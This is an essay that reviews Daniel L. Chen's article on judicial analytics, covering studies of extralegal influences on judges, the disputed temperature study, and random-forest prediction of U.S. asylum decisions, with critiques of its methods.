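# Daniel L. Chen's "Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law"

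## What the article argues and where it came from

Judicial analytics is the statistical study or prediction of judges' decisions from data on cases, courts and the judges themselves. In *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* (2018), the economist Daniel L. Chen brings together his own studies in the field, nearly all of them on U.S. courts. He uses them to argue that data on past rulings can reveal improper influences on rulings, show which judges pay little attention to the facts of a case, and help measure how rulings affect society.

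Daniel L. Chen has a doctorate in economics from MIT (2004) and a law degree from Harvard (2009), according to the Toulouse School of Economics page *Daniel L. Chen*. The page also lists a senior research post at the CNRS, the French national research centre, since 2018. In a note on the article's first page, Chen explains that he worked from the transcript of a presentation, and he dates the first draft to August 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published the article online on 10 December 2018 and in print in its 2019 volume.

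The article began as a talk, and Chen moves quickly from chart to chart, calls the findings "scene setters", and refers the reader to his other papers for the theory and detail. Several of those papers were still unpublished drafts in 2018. He does not test any system in a working court. The article is therefore best read as an overview of a research programme, and the strength of each finding depends on the study behind it.

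### The courts and the data

Federal courts in the United States have three levels. District courts hold trials and pass sentence. A party who loses there can appeal to a court of appeals, also called a circuit court, and very few cases go on to the Supreme Court. In his lecture slides *AI and Rule of Law*, Chen counts 327,000 cases a year in 94 district courts, 67,000 in 12 circuits and about 100 in the Supreme Court. Circuit court decisions are therefore usually final. Circuit judges hold office for life and hear cases without a jury, in panels of three drawn from a pool of 8 to 40. Immigration courts, which decide whether to grant asylum to people who fear persecution at home, are separate from these courts and belong to the Department of Justice, though an applicant who loses can eventually appeal to a circuit court.

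American courts follow the common law tradition, in which judges make law as they decide cases. A circuit court's ruling sets a precedent that later courts must follow within that circuit but not in others. Two neighbouring states can therefore have different federal rules on the same question for years, and an economist can compare them.

Chen's comparisons also depend on random assignment, the allocation of cases to judges by chance. A harsh judge and a lenient one then receive the same mix of cases over time, so a lasting gap between their rulings must come from the judges. Chen treats assignment in the circuit courts as random, but this assumption is less secure than it looks. In *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Chilton and Levy (2015) collected more than 10,000 panels from all twelve regional circuits between 2008 and 2013. They compared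 how Republican appointees were distributed across these panels and across more than a billion random panels generated by computer. Several circuits departed from chance, and Chilton and Levy were roughly 97 percent confident that luck could not explain the overall pattern.

They suspect only innocent scheduling causes, such as holidays, recusals and the preferences of semi-retired judges. Levy, in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, goes further and argues that courts can have good reasons to depart from random selection. How much this weakens Chen's argument depends on how cases reach a panel once it exists. A holiday rota that tilts some panels to the right does little harm if cases are still assigned blindly, but a good deal if certain kinds of case tend to arrive in those weeks.

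The data are very large for legal research. Chen digitised about 380,000 circuit court cases, with a million votes by judges, going back to 1891, when Congress created the appeals courts in their present form. He linked them to biographical details of 268 judges and to a 5 percent sample of cases in which researchers had coded over 400 features by hand, including whether each vote was liberal or conservative. He also has millions of criminal sentences from the district courts since 1992, which he matched to named judges through a freedom of information request. Other data include recordings of Supreme Court arguments since 1955 and a decade of files from a New Orleans prosecutor's office, which Chen calls a district attorney's office in one place and a federal office in another, although district attorneys are local prosecutors. He also gives two figures for the asylum records, a million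 in the list of data and half a million decisions in the analysis, but some inconsistency is to be expected in a talk.

### Three claims and a borrowed title

Chen first claims that rulings are influenced by extralegal factors, which should have no legal bearing on them. His examples include the approach of a presidential election and the result of a football game. He calls a measured pattern of such influence a behavioral anomaly.

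Chen infers from these anomalies that some judges had only a weak preference between the outcomes on the merits, which he calls indifference. A football result could hardly sway a judge with a firm legal view of the case, so a judge who was swayed by one was presumably indifferent. Researchers can't list every stray influence on a judge, let alone collect data on all of them, so Chen's second claim is that prediction models can detect indifference without identifying these influences. In a companion chapter, *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, he reasons that where a model predicts rulings poorly, the facts of the case may not be pushing the judge strongly either way, which leaves more room for bias.

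The third claim is about the effects of rulings rather than their causes. Suppose a circuit court makes it easier for the state to seize land, and the local economy then grows. The ruling may have caused the growth, or a booming region may have produced both. To tell which, a researcher needs rulings that were decided partly by chance. The random assignment of judges provides them, because a judge's background helps to predict the vote. Chen adds that extralegal factors could serve the same purpose, provided they have nothing to do with the case. He acknowledges "a tension", because the biases that reformers would like to remove from the law are useful to researchers studying its effects. The predictions in this third use help to calculate how the law affects people, and Chen says explicitly that they would not suggest a decision to a judge.

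The title comes from Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), which describes the rise of the market economy in England. Chen takes from it only the idea that people came to think differently about economic life and began to behave more like the calculating agents of economic theory. He suggests that American law went through a similar change over the last century, as lawyers and judges came to argue from a rule's consequences, above all its efficiency. Judicial analytics "might be the next step", from theorising about the consequences of law to measuring them, and from a focus on efficiency to a focus on fairness. Chen leaves out Polanyi's criticism of the self-regulating market and his account of how societies protect themselves against it, which takes up much of the book.

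There is decent evidence, some of it Chen's own, that the first transformation happened and that economic reasoning changed how judges decided cases. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied an intensive economics course that trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges who had taken the course used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed more and longer prison sentences.

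Measurement lagged behind, and Chen's example is *Kelo v. City of New London*, the 2005 case in which the Supreme Court let a city take private homes for a development scheme. The justices disagreed about whether such seizures help the economy or merely take from the poor, and Chen says they speculated where they could have used data. (He counts Justice Ginsburg among the dissenters, but she joined the majority.) He also points out that both conservative and liberal judges wanted evidence. Richard Posner, a conservative appeals judge, wanted it for weighing costs against benefits, while Justice Stephen Breyer, a liberal, wanted it so that rulings would accord with the democratic will. Chen's method does not settle which of these purposes the measurements should serve.

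### Sorting what may count from what may not

Chen sets out his idea of fairness in a short formal passage. Call the outcome of a case Y; in an asylum case, Y is grant or denial. Call the factors that ought to matter X, and those that ought not to matter W. Then

Y = f(X) + ε

where f is the rule that turns the relevant facts into a decision and ε, the error, is whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Chen places two conditions on W. The outcome must be independent of it, so that knowing W would not help anyone guess the ruling. The spread of the error must be independent of it too. This second condition is less obvious and rather interesting. Imagine a court in which men and women win equally often, but in which the women's rulings scatter widely around what the facts would suggest while the men's follow the facts closely. The averages match, and yet the women face a lottery that the men do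 not.

Taken literally, the first condition is strict. If a factor in W is correlated with something in X, as when one group of defendants has longer criminal records on average, outcomes will differ between groups even under a judge who looks only at the records. A weaker condition would require independence only among cases with the same X. The two versions are equivalent for football scores and the weather, which have no connection with the merits of a case. They can differ greatly for race, and Chen does not say which he means.

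Chen separates the X's from the W's using the control principle, the thesis in moral philosophy that we can fairly judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. The X's are consequences of a person's choices and the W's are not. His slides list race, gender, masculinity, name, football, weather, the judge's lunchtime and the preceding case as W's.

Chen then sets out three criteria of fairness, the first two of which come from letting parts of the equation vary between judges. If the rule f differs, the predicted outcome of the same application depends on who hears it, which lawyers have long complained about. If the error also differs, a model will predict some judges' decisions accurately and others' poorly, even with the same information about their cases. Chen calls this gap in accuracy "difference in indifference" and reads it as a sign that some judges are more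 open than others to unrecorded influences. The third criterion is early predictability, or how accurately a model can predict a decision from what is known when the case opens, before the judge hears it. High accuracy at that stage raises the worry that the judge had decided in advance.

An invented example shows how these criteria can give different results. Judges Adams and Baker are each randomly assigned 100 asylum cases. In half of them the applicant has solid documents, which come to light only at the hearing. Adams grants all 50 documented cases and denies the rest. Baker grants 30 of the documented cases and 20 of the others. Both have a grant rate of 50 percent, and for both the best forecast is "grant" with documents and "deny" without, so there is no problem under the first criterion. But that forecast is right every time for Adams and only 60 times in 100 for Baker, so something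 other than the documents is influencing Baker's decisions. If Baker instead denied 95 of the 100 cases regardless of the documents, the predicted outcome for a documented applicant would depend on the judge. A forecast made on the first day, knowing only who the judge is, would then be 95 percent accurate for Baker but only 50 percent accurate for Adams.

Baker looks bad in the first version for being hard to predict and in the second for being easy to predict, but the two complaints are compatible because the forecasts use different information. A judge who attends to the evidence should be hard to forecast before the hearing and easy to forecast afterwards, given a full record of what came out. Real court files contain no such record, which is the weak point of the second criterion. If a judge listens closely to testimony that no database holds, the model cannot distinguish that judge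 from one who is drifting. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017), which first drew the distinction between predictions and prediction accuracy, Chen and his three co-authors concede that the court database may omit information that bears on the decision.

### Why an accurate model can be a bad judge

Some people are interested in predicting rulings because they hope, or fear, that a program that does it well enough could replace judges. Chen objects that accuracy "is not always a good thing". A model learns from past rulings. If judges were more lenient after their team won, a model that uses the score will predict their rulings better than one that does not, so the most accurate model is the one that relies most on legally irrelevant factors (W). If that model replaced judges, it would keep deciding cases partly on football results. Testing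 it against past decisions would not reveal the fault, because those decisions were influenced by the same factors.

Chen adds that a single landmark case can overturn decades of rulings. A model trained on those rulings would then reflect law that is no longer in force.

I read Chen's position as conditional, not as opposition to automated judging as such. In his view, if we want to replace judges, the machines should be free of the judges' foibles, and someone must first remove the bias from the predictions. He does not explain how to do that. Deleting the W's from the data is not enough, because a model can often reconstruct a deleted factor from correlated ones, as it might guess an applicant's nationality from the language he speaks. People also have to recognize a bias before they can remove it.

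### The trouble with nationality

The control principle is a poor guide on that last point, as asylum, the field from which Chen draws much of his evidence, shows. American law grants asylum to people who fear persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. Yet nobody chooses a nationality, so the control principle would place it among the W's, which a fair court would ignore. Race is on Chen's list of things that should not count, but it is also part of the legal definition of a refugee. An applicant's country also matters because the danger of going back depends on it. Dunn and colleagues accept this when they write that in a large-scale violent conflict the country and the date of application might properly settle a case by themselves.

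The principle was made for a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that the debate about it mainly concerns responsibility, praise and blame. An asylum judge is not supposed to assign any of these. Courts do not follow the principle consistently even where blame is the issue, as in criminal law. American law generally punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, even though the difference may depend on whether the victim happened to stumble.

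It also fails in the other direction. How masculine a lawyer sounds is on the list of W's, but a lawyer can change his voice to some extent, and Chen describes his courtroom recordings as data on "mutable characteristics". Judges should ignore a lawyer's voice because it has no bearing on whether the client is right.

In practice, the law separates X from W, and legal relevance is the better test. Using that test changes nothing for most of Chen's anomalies, since no legal theory treats football as relevant, but it matters a great deal for nationality. In the data that Dunn and colleagues used, judges granted 53 percent of applications from China and about 9 percent of those from El Salvador. Conditions in the two countries might justify that gap, or prejudice might explain part of it, and the equation gives no way to tell.

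## Studies of elections, football, birthdays and other influences on judges

Unlike nationality, most of the influences that Chen collects are plainly irrelevant in law. The difficulty is showing statistically that they are real and large enough to matter.

The usual tool is regression, which estimates how rulings differ when one factor changes and the other recorded factors stay the same. Its estimates can be misleading when the factor is correlated with something unrecorded that also affects rulings. For example, if a court hears more violent cases in summer and the data don't record the violence, its judges will look harsher in hot weather even if heat has no effect on them. The better studies therefore use factors that vary more or less by chance, such as whether a hearing falls on the defendant's birthday.

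### Elections

Circuit judges are not elected, yet Chen reports that they dissent more often as a presidential election approaches. The figures come from a 2017 *Journal of Law and Economics* paper he wrote with Carlos Berdejó. On average, 8 percent of cases have a dissent, but the rate is 5 to 6 percentage points higher in the quarter before an election than in the quarter after it. By comparison, putting Republican and Democratic appointees on the same panel adds only 1.5 points. Panels also reverse the district courts about 5 points more often in the quarter before an election, against a usual rate of 27 percent. Dissents become rarer in wartime, and Chen's explanation is that elections strengthen party loyalties while wars weaken them.

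The election pattern appears only when Chen dates cases by the ruling's publication, which he takes as a sign that elections influence judges temporarily. But judges have some control over when an opinion comes out, and the pattern could also arise if they issued more of the contested ones before an election. The dissent rate would then rise even if no judge changed a vote. Chen's reversal analysis controls for the season and the type of legal issue, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

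Chen makes the bolder claim that elections push precedent, and so the law itself, towards the party of the judges. He tests this by checking whether panels made up entirely of one party's appointees follow party lines more closely in the last quarter. The evidence is thin. Economists usually require significance at the 5 percent level, but two of the article's four versions of the estimate are significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that large up to one time in ten, and the other two are not significant even at that level.

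### The previous case and the previous day's game

The best supported anomaly concerns the order of asylum cases. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) asked whether a judge who has just granted asylum is less likely to grant it to the next applicant. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens out quickly, so that after several heads a tail is due. A judge who shares it may expect a weak application after a strong one, or may worry about looking soft after two grants in a row. Chen's article reports that, across 106,071 decisions, a grant lowers the chance of a grant in the next case by 1 to 2 percentage points. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue's largest estimate is 3.3 percentage points, and they calculate that the order of cases reverses about 2 percent of decisions.

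Courts assign the cases to judges at random and judges take them in the order of filing, so strong applications should not tend to follow weak ones. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue also control for how often other judges in the same court have recently granted asylum, in case the mix of applicants is shifting. The effect is stronger after a longer run of similar decisions and among judges who grant about half their cases, and it is weaker among experienced judges. Loan officers in an Indian experiment and baseball umpires showed the same habit. The researchers had precise records of where each pitch went, so they could identify the umpires' mistakes.

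The cause is less certain. A judge with a private quota would also grant less often after a grant, but would respond only to the number of recent grants, whereas these judges react especially to the latest one. Another possibility is contrast, where an ordinary application looks worse after an excellent one. If so, the strength of the previous case should affect the next decision even after accounting for how the previous case was decided. The researchers found no sign of this, but they could measure strength only roughly and concede that they cannot rule contrast out.

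The football result builds on work by Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that judges in Louisiana responded to the wins and losses of a local team. Chen reports a similar effect among asylum judges. In 22,282 decisions, a grant was 3.7 percentage points more likely on the day after a win in the National Football League than on the day after a loss. He says the effect comes entirely from cases in which the applicant had no lawyer. This is plausible, since a lawyer may keep the judge's attention on the merits. However, "entirely" is too strong, because the estimated difference between applicants with and without lawyers is significant only at the 10 percent level.

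### Birthdays, initials and voices

Chen and Philippe (2023), in *Clash of norms judicial leniency on defendant birthdays*, use a more convincing source of random variation. They checked that hearings fall on defendants' birthdays about one time in 365, as they should if nobody is arranging the dates. In 4.2 million French convictions, a hearing on the defendant's birthday lowered the likelihood of a prison sentence by 1 percentage point from 72 percent and took about four days off an average term of 125. Both estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, although the second becomes more significant when the researchers cap very long sentences. There was no similar effect on the days just before and after.

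American federal judges give sentences in months, sometimes with a few days added. Chen and Philippe studied about 600,000 sentences and found that the defendant's birthday had no effect on the number of months. The added days fell by a third, but the average was only 0.36 of a day, so the reduction was about three hours on a sentence of nearly four years. Judges did not remove the extra day from sentences of a year and a day, which suggests that the reduction was real leniency. Prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year, so removing that day would have left them worse off.

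Chen and Philippe's estimates changed between their working paper, posted in June 2018 and last revised in 2020, and the article published in 2023. The working paper's abstract reports that sentences on birthdays were 3 percent shorter in France and 15 percent shorter in New Orleans. The 2023 article reports 5 to 6 percent for France and omits New Orleans. The French figure changed partly because of how it was measured. Four days off 125 is 3 percent, but a logarithmic scale produces 6 percent because it gives great weight to short sentences that are reduced to nothing. Chen also says in the 2018 article that French judges are lenient only if the defendant is in the room. The later figures are about 7 percent for defendants who attended and 3 percent for those who did not, but the second is so imprecise that the two groups may not differ.

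Chen's result on initials also comes from New Orleans, where judges gave 8 percent longer sentences to defendants who shared their first initial. The effect was larger for defendants whom the police had recorded as "Negro" rather than "Black". He suggests that judges distance themselves from offenders who remind them of themselves. That may be right, but if the sentences had been shorter instead, judges' fondness for their own initials would have explained the result just as well.

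In the study of voices, raters listened to recordings of Supreme Court lawyers saying the same opening sentence and scored how masculine each sounded. Men who sounded less masculine were more likely to win, mainly because of the votes of Democratic appointees. A first version of the study appeared in *PLOS ONE* in 2016. Lawyers were not randomly assigned to cases, though, since clients and firms choose them. Chen suggests that some firms may prefer masculine-sounding men even if they win less often, in which case part of the pattern would come from hiring rather than from judges' reactions to voices.

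Chen took the football result from his own 2017 paper, and he and Philippe still cited it in that form in 2023.

### The dispute over temperature

The article also reports that asylum judges are more lenient in good weather than in extreme weather. Chen cites a study by two other economists, Heyes and Saberian's *Temperature and Decisions* (2019), which has since become the most closely examined in the field. They analysed 207,000 asylum cases from 2000 to 2004, comparing hotter and cooler days while holding constant the judge, the applicant's nationality, and the city and time of year. An increase of 10°F lowered the chance of a grant by 1.07 percentage points, or 6.55 percent of the usual rate, even though the judges sat in air-conditioned buildings. The effect nearly disappeared when they substituted the weather of the day before or the day after, which seemed to confirm the finding.

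Harvard law professor Holger Spamann examined Heyes and Saberian's data and code and reported several errors in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022). They had matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, with weather from Arlington, Texas, and calculated daytime averages using Greenwich time. Their analysis omitted all 47,555 cases from 2001 because that year lacked readings for carbon monoxide, which was only a control variable. In about 27 percent of the cases, the applicant had withdrawn or abandoned the claim and no judge had ruled on the merits, but Heyes and Saberian counted these as denials.

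Correcting the places and times changed the estimate from -1.07 to -0.67. Better handling of the pollution data brought it to -0.48, and keeping only the judges' own decisions brought it to -0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -1.12 to +0.34. Spamann then extended the sample to 1990–2019, which gave him more than 600,000 decisions and an estimate of +0.30. If anything, heat now appeared to help applicants. He doesn't believe this result either, and the most cautious version of his confidence interval just includes zero. He also found no effect of temperature on whether judges sent people to prison, or for how long, in some 470,000 federal criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003.

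Heyes and Saberian replied in *Correction to Temperature and Decisions* (2022). They accepted several corrections and acknowledged that the finding did not extend to other decades, but maintained that their main results were "qualitatively unchanged". Their new estimate was -0.97, but it excluded all Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the sample, whom the original study had included. Many of these applicants were fleeing forced abortion or sterilisation under China's one-child policy, and American law had a special provision for them with an annual cap. Heyes and Saberian argued that judges decided such claims by different criteria and on clearer facts. Spamann found that the estimate was -0.37 when the Chinese cases were included.

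In *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, David Roodman (2025) of the foundation Open Philanthropy reviews the exchange as a judge would and finds strongly for Spamann. One judge of the period granted asylum to none of the Chinese applicants and another granted it to 90 percent, but judges should have decided those cases alike if the law had left them little discretion. When Roodman ran Heyes and Saberian's method on the Chinese cases alone, he found that hot weather made a grant considerably more likely.

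He also checked their finding that heat made California's parole board stricter. The effect was -3.6 points per 10°F in their revised figures for 2012–15, but -0.4 and indistinguishable from zero in the data for 2016–19. Roodman could not exactly reproduce one of Spamann's estimates, but he came close.

Roodman concludes that the original result was a product of "filtration", his word for all the ways in which striking results get through to readers and dull ones drop out. This need not involve dishonesty. Researchers make dozens of defensible choices about what to include, and tend to stop when the result looks interesting. (Heyes has himself published research on this problem.)

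Some other studies find effects of heat. Roodman notes that Behrer and Bolotnyy (2024) found that Texas judges dismissed fewer cases on days above 90°F and gave those convicted longer sentences and higher fines. Craigie, Taraz and Zapryanova matched Indian trial court records to daily temperatures in each district and found more convictions in hotter weather. Evans and Siminski (2021), however, found practically no effect in New South Wales. Nobody has examined the Texas and Indian studies as closely as Spamann examined the asylum one. An effect is more plausible where the courtroom itself gets hot, as many Indian trial courts may well do, but that would not support the claim about American asylum judges. Spamann tested rain, cloud and wind along with temperature and found no sign of a weather effect, so Chen's own weather result looks doubtful too.

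### Why false positives are likely

If a researcher tests twenty factors that have no influence on judges and accepts any result significant at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false discovery is 64 percent, assuming the tests are independent. A large dataset offers more factors to try, more subgroups to examine and more ways to define the outcome, though it doesn't make any single test more likely to produce a significant result by chance. It also makes estimates precise enough that small faults in the data can be mistaken for small effects on judges.

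Every factor in Chen's survey has an effect of some kind, and he does not say how many others he tried. He did choose the factors from theories in economics and psychology rather than simply searching the data for correlations, but that makes the results more credible only if the theory predicts the direction of the effect in advance. The theories behind the effects of matching initials and time of day could have accommodated either result.

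Chen cites a study of Israeli parole boards by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in which the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent to nearly zero over each session and recovered after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tended to hear unrepresented prisoners, who seldom succeed, at the end of a session. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern persisted when they took this into account, but Spamann counts it among the influences on judges that have proved spurious. Chen found that asylum judges were more lenient just before lunch, when the Israeli boards were harshest. He notes the difference, but calls the two results consistent "in that there are time effects".

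Chen has since helped to produce some of the best evidence that selective reporting is a problem. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, used more than 5 million criminal cases to test whether judges favour defendants of their own gender or religion, and found that on average they do not. The researchers could rule out an effect of even 0.6 points, whereas similarly designed studies in other countries had typically reported 5 to 20. When they pooled those earlier studies, the pattern of results suggested that some studies with null findings had never been published. They did find favouritism where judge and defendant shared a rare surname, and the final version (2025) retains this finding.

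Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender*, found that Kenyan judges do show in-group bias, favouring defendants of their own gender and ethnic group. A finding from one country's courts is therefore weak evidence about another's.

Extralegal factors may not always make rulings worse. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) covers about half a million cases and 10,000 judges. The fast lasts from dawn to sunset, so its length varies with latitude and season, and the researchers compared Muslim judges with non-Muslim ones. According to a summary of the study, each extra hour of fasting made Muslim judges 10 percent more likely to acquit, and higher courts were 4 percent less likely to reverse their decisions. The researchers credit moral reflection, which they think outweighs hunger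 and fatigue.

If they are right, a measured anomaly is not necessarily an error. But the reversal rate is an imperfect measure of quality. A convicted defendant has an obvious reason to appeal, while the other side may have less reason to appeal an acquittal, so a more lenient court might be reversed less often without judging any better.

### How much these effects matter

Even a sound study of this kind establishes only an average effect. If the football estimate is right, about four more of every 100 applicants without lawyers will receive asylum when their cases come up the day after a win rather than a loss, but nobody can tell which four. An applicant who was denied asylum after the team lost cannot show that the game changed the decision, since she would most likely have been denied anyway. The average also doesn't show how the influence is spread among judges, because a small effect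 on every judge can produce the same figure as a large effect on a few.

Other methods have the same limit. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 American civil cases. For 6 to 8 percent of judges, they could predict rulings to a significant degree from the precedents the judges had cited early in their careers. They say this does not prove that any specific judge is biased, which would require a closer look at the context. Adding up the known anomalies would not show how many rulings go wrong, either. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed the research on judges and found no usable estimate of how many cases politics, prejudice or other misjudgment had skewed. They add that scholars mostly look for judges' failings, which probably makes judges seem worse than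 they are.

The differences between judges are much larger than the effects of any of these influences. Spamann ranks asylum judges by how often they grant asylum, after adjusting for the applicant's nationality and other recorded features of the case. The judge a quarter of the way from the top grants asylum over 20 percentage points more often than the judge a quarter of the way from the bottom. This gap is more than five times the football effect and at least ten times the effect of the previous case.

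## Predicting asylum decisions and measuring the effects of precedent

Judges differ so much in how often they grant asylum that anyone who knows which judge has a case can make a fair guess at the outcome. In San Francisco, one judge granted 90.6 percent of asylum applications and another 2.9 percent, according to the slides *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts* (2018). TRAC, a research organisation that compiles immigration court records, used figures up to August 2025 and again found the widest differences in San Francisco.

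Chen's article draws on two conference papers that built models to predict asylum decisions. In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, Chen and Eagel (2017) analysed 492,903 decisions by 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. Dunn and colleagues used 602,500 records from the same courts.

Both papers use a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of questions (is the applicant from China? did the case open before 2001?) to reach a forecast. The program builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases and chooses each question from a random subset of the available facts, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The final forecast is the one that most trees give. Dunn and colleagues trained their forests on 482,000 records and tested them on the other 120,500.

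| Information in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always forecast a denial) | 65% |
| Judge | 71% |
| Judge and opening date | 73% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and opening date | 78% |
| Full model | 82% |

Judges granted 35 percent of the applications in the test data, so always predicting "denied" would be right 65 percent of the time, which is the baseline in the first row. Using the judge's identity adds only six points to that. The full model roughly halves the baseline's errors, from 35 to 18 in 100 cases. If we pick one granted and one denied application at random, the full model rates the granted one as more likely to succeed 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

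Chen labels the full model "at case completion" and compares its accuracy with the 78 percent achieved using information available when the case opens. But Dunn and colleagues describe the full model as using facts available when the applicant first receives notice of the hearing, such as language, type of application and the judge's work history. If that description is right, both models make early forecasts, and the four-point difference in accuracy doesn't show how much the court proceedings improve the forecast.

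Chen and Eagel did use information up to the day of the decision, and they report 82 percent accuracy by 2013. However, judges granted only a quarter of the applications in their data, so always predicting denial would have been right 75 percent of the time. Their table of errors implies 78 percent accuracy over the whole period, three points better. Chen repeats their statement that about 40 percent of the errors came from Congolese applicants in one New York court. That can't be right for the whole period, because it would mean more than 43,000 Congolese cases, and even the fifth most common nationality in Dunn and colleagues' larger dataset had fewer than 28,000.

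Some of Chen and Eagel's inputs also used information from after the case being predicted. A judge's average grant rate, for instance, included later decisions. Without these inputs the average accuracy was 79 percent, but the weights changed a good deal. In his article, Chen attributes the forecasts mostly to judges' characteristics and recent trends in rulings, and about a third to information on the case, the court and the news. In the model without the later information, the first group accounts for 47 percent and the second for 46 percent.

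### What an early forecast can show

Chen reasons that if a model can forecast a decision before the judge has heard the applicant, the judge may be relying on a stereotype or a snap judgment. Immigration courts are crowded, and psychologists have found that time pressure and distraction encourage such shortcuts.

The problem with this inference is that judges with extreme grant rates look predictable however much care they take. If a judge grants 5 percent of applications, always predicting denial is 95 percent accurate, whether the judge dismisses applicants on sight or listens to each of them for days and then applies a very demanding standard. For a judge who grants half, always predicting the same outcome is only 50 percent accurate. Dunn and colleagues concede that some of the pattern they found may arise mechanically from grant rates.

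A fairer measure than accuracy is the improvement over always guessing a judge's more common decision. Suppose a model is 96 percent accurate for a judge who grants 5 percent of asylum claims and 75 percent accurate for a judge who grants half. The model improves on the constant guess by one percentage point for the first judge and 25 for the second, so nationality and the other recorded facts help far more in predicting the second judge's decisions, even though the model is less accurate for that judge.

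Grant rates also change over time. TRAC reports that judges granted over half of asylum claims earlier in President Biden's term but only 5.5 percent in June 2026. Always predicting denial would now be correct about 94 percent of the time, well above any accuracy in the table.

Chen's second piece of evidence is the number of hearing sessions per case. Judges with middling grant rates are hard to forecast, but they hold more sessions than judges who rarely grant asylum. This suggests that they are not "simply flipping a coin", since a judge who did that would have no reason to gather more information. Judges with high grant rates also hold more sessions than the harsh ones, so the suspicion of snap judgment falls mainly on judges who nearly always deny asylum.

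This is only suggestive. A session may just deal with scheduling, and a judge can sit through several and still decide on a whim. Courts randomly assign cases only among their own judges, but Chen compares judges across the country. Dunn and colleagues report grant rates of 51 percent in New York and 23 percent in Florida. If harsher courts also happened to run shorter proceedings, low grant rates would coincide with few sessions even if no judge was careless.

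### When high and low accuracy both look bad

In his companion chapter, Chen instead treats low accuracy as the warning sign. The two worries are compatible if the second forecast uses a full record of the hearing, as the example of the invented judges Adams and Baker showed. But the asylum database contains almost nothing about what applicants said in court, so in practice the same kind of model has to serve both purposes. A judge then looks prejudiced if the model predicts their decisions with 95 percent accuracy and indifferent if it does so with 60 percent, and it is hard to say what score would count in a judge's favour. The hearing counts add to the difficulty because they suggest that less predictable judges are more attentive.

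Part of the confusion comes from the word "indifference". In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses* (2018), Chen uses it both for a judge who doesn't mind which side wins and for one who ignores the applicant's circumstances. The first judge's rulings should be erratic, but the second's should be uniform.

In the same paper, Chen adds that an indifferent judge is less predictable "holding fixed the prediction". This can be true of prison sentences, since two judges might both give an average of 40 months for the same kind of offence while one ranges from 38 to 42 and the other from 10 to 70. But asylum is a yes-or-no decision, so if p is a judge's probability of granting it to applicants with a given record, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), and two judges with the same p must have the same variance.

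If one judge denies 95 percent of a certain kind of applicant and another denies 55 percent, the model forecasts "denied" for both and is right far more often for the first. The gap in accuracy arises only because the model gives the same forecast for two very different probabilities. For asylum, then, what Chen calls "difference in indifference" is largely the familiar disparity between judges in how often they grant asylum to similar applicants. Chen and Eagel acknowledge that they could have forecast probabilities instead.

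Chen also suggests comparing each judge's decisions with the model's forecasts of them. If the decisions are better than the forecasts, the judge is presumably using relevant facts that the database lacks. If they are worse, irrelevant facts may be influencing the judge. This is a better test, but it requires an independent measure of a good decision. The *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts* slides use appeals, assuming that a successful appeal against a denial means the judge made a mistake. That assumption fits Haitian cases poorly, because many Haitians whom judges had refused before 2009 won asylum after the 2010 earthquake, which the judges could not have foreseen.

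### Predictable judges who follow rules

More recent research gives reasons to doubt both of Chen's warning signs. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Eric Chen (of Duke University) and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated all the small decision trees that fit the rulings about equally well. In about 18 percent of cases, every tree got the ruling wrong.

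Under Chen's theory, we would look for indifference in these cases. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of them and found an ordinary explanation every time. Someone had ticked two contradictory boxes on a form, or the defendant had a history in another county, or the assault was worse than its legal category suggested. This is strong evidence against treating low accuracy as indifference, although it relies partly on the magistrates' written reasons, and a magistrate is unlikely to record being in a bad mood.

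Manchanda and colleagues then removed the unexplained cases and fitted one tree to each magistrate, with at most five levels of questions. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. This result is inflated by the removal of the unexplained cases. For one magistrate, the best tree matched only 66 percent of decisions before they were removed and 92 percent after. The comparison between magistrates is more informative. Each gave similar defendants the same outcome 76 percent of the time, but different magistrates agreed on similar defendants only about 55 percent of the time. This suggests that most magistrates apply something like a rule, which is hardly a fault in itself, and that the unfairness arises because their rules differ.

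Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, reached a similar conclusion about French appeal judges, who have wide discretion over where children live after their parents separate. Zambrano trained some models on individual judges' past rulings and a general model on 20 to 100 times as many rulings by all the judges. The best single-judge models scored 92.85 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, compared with 82.63 percent for the general model. The single-judge models did not predict other judges' rulings well.

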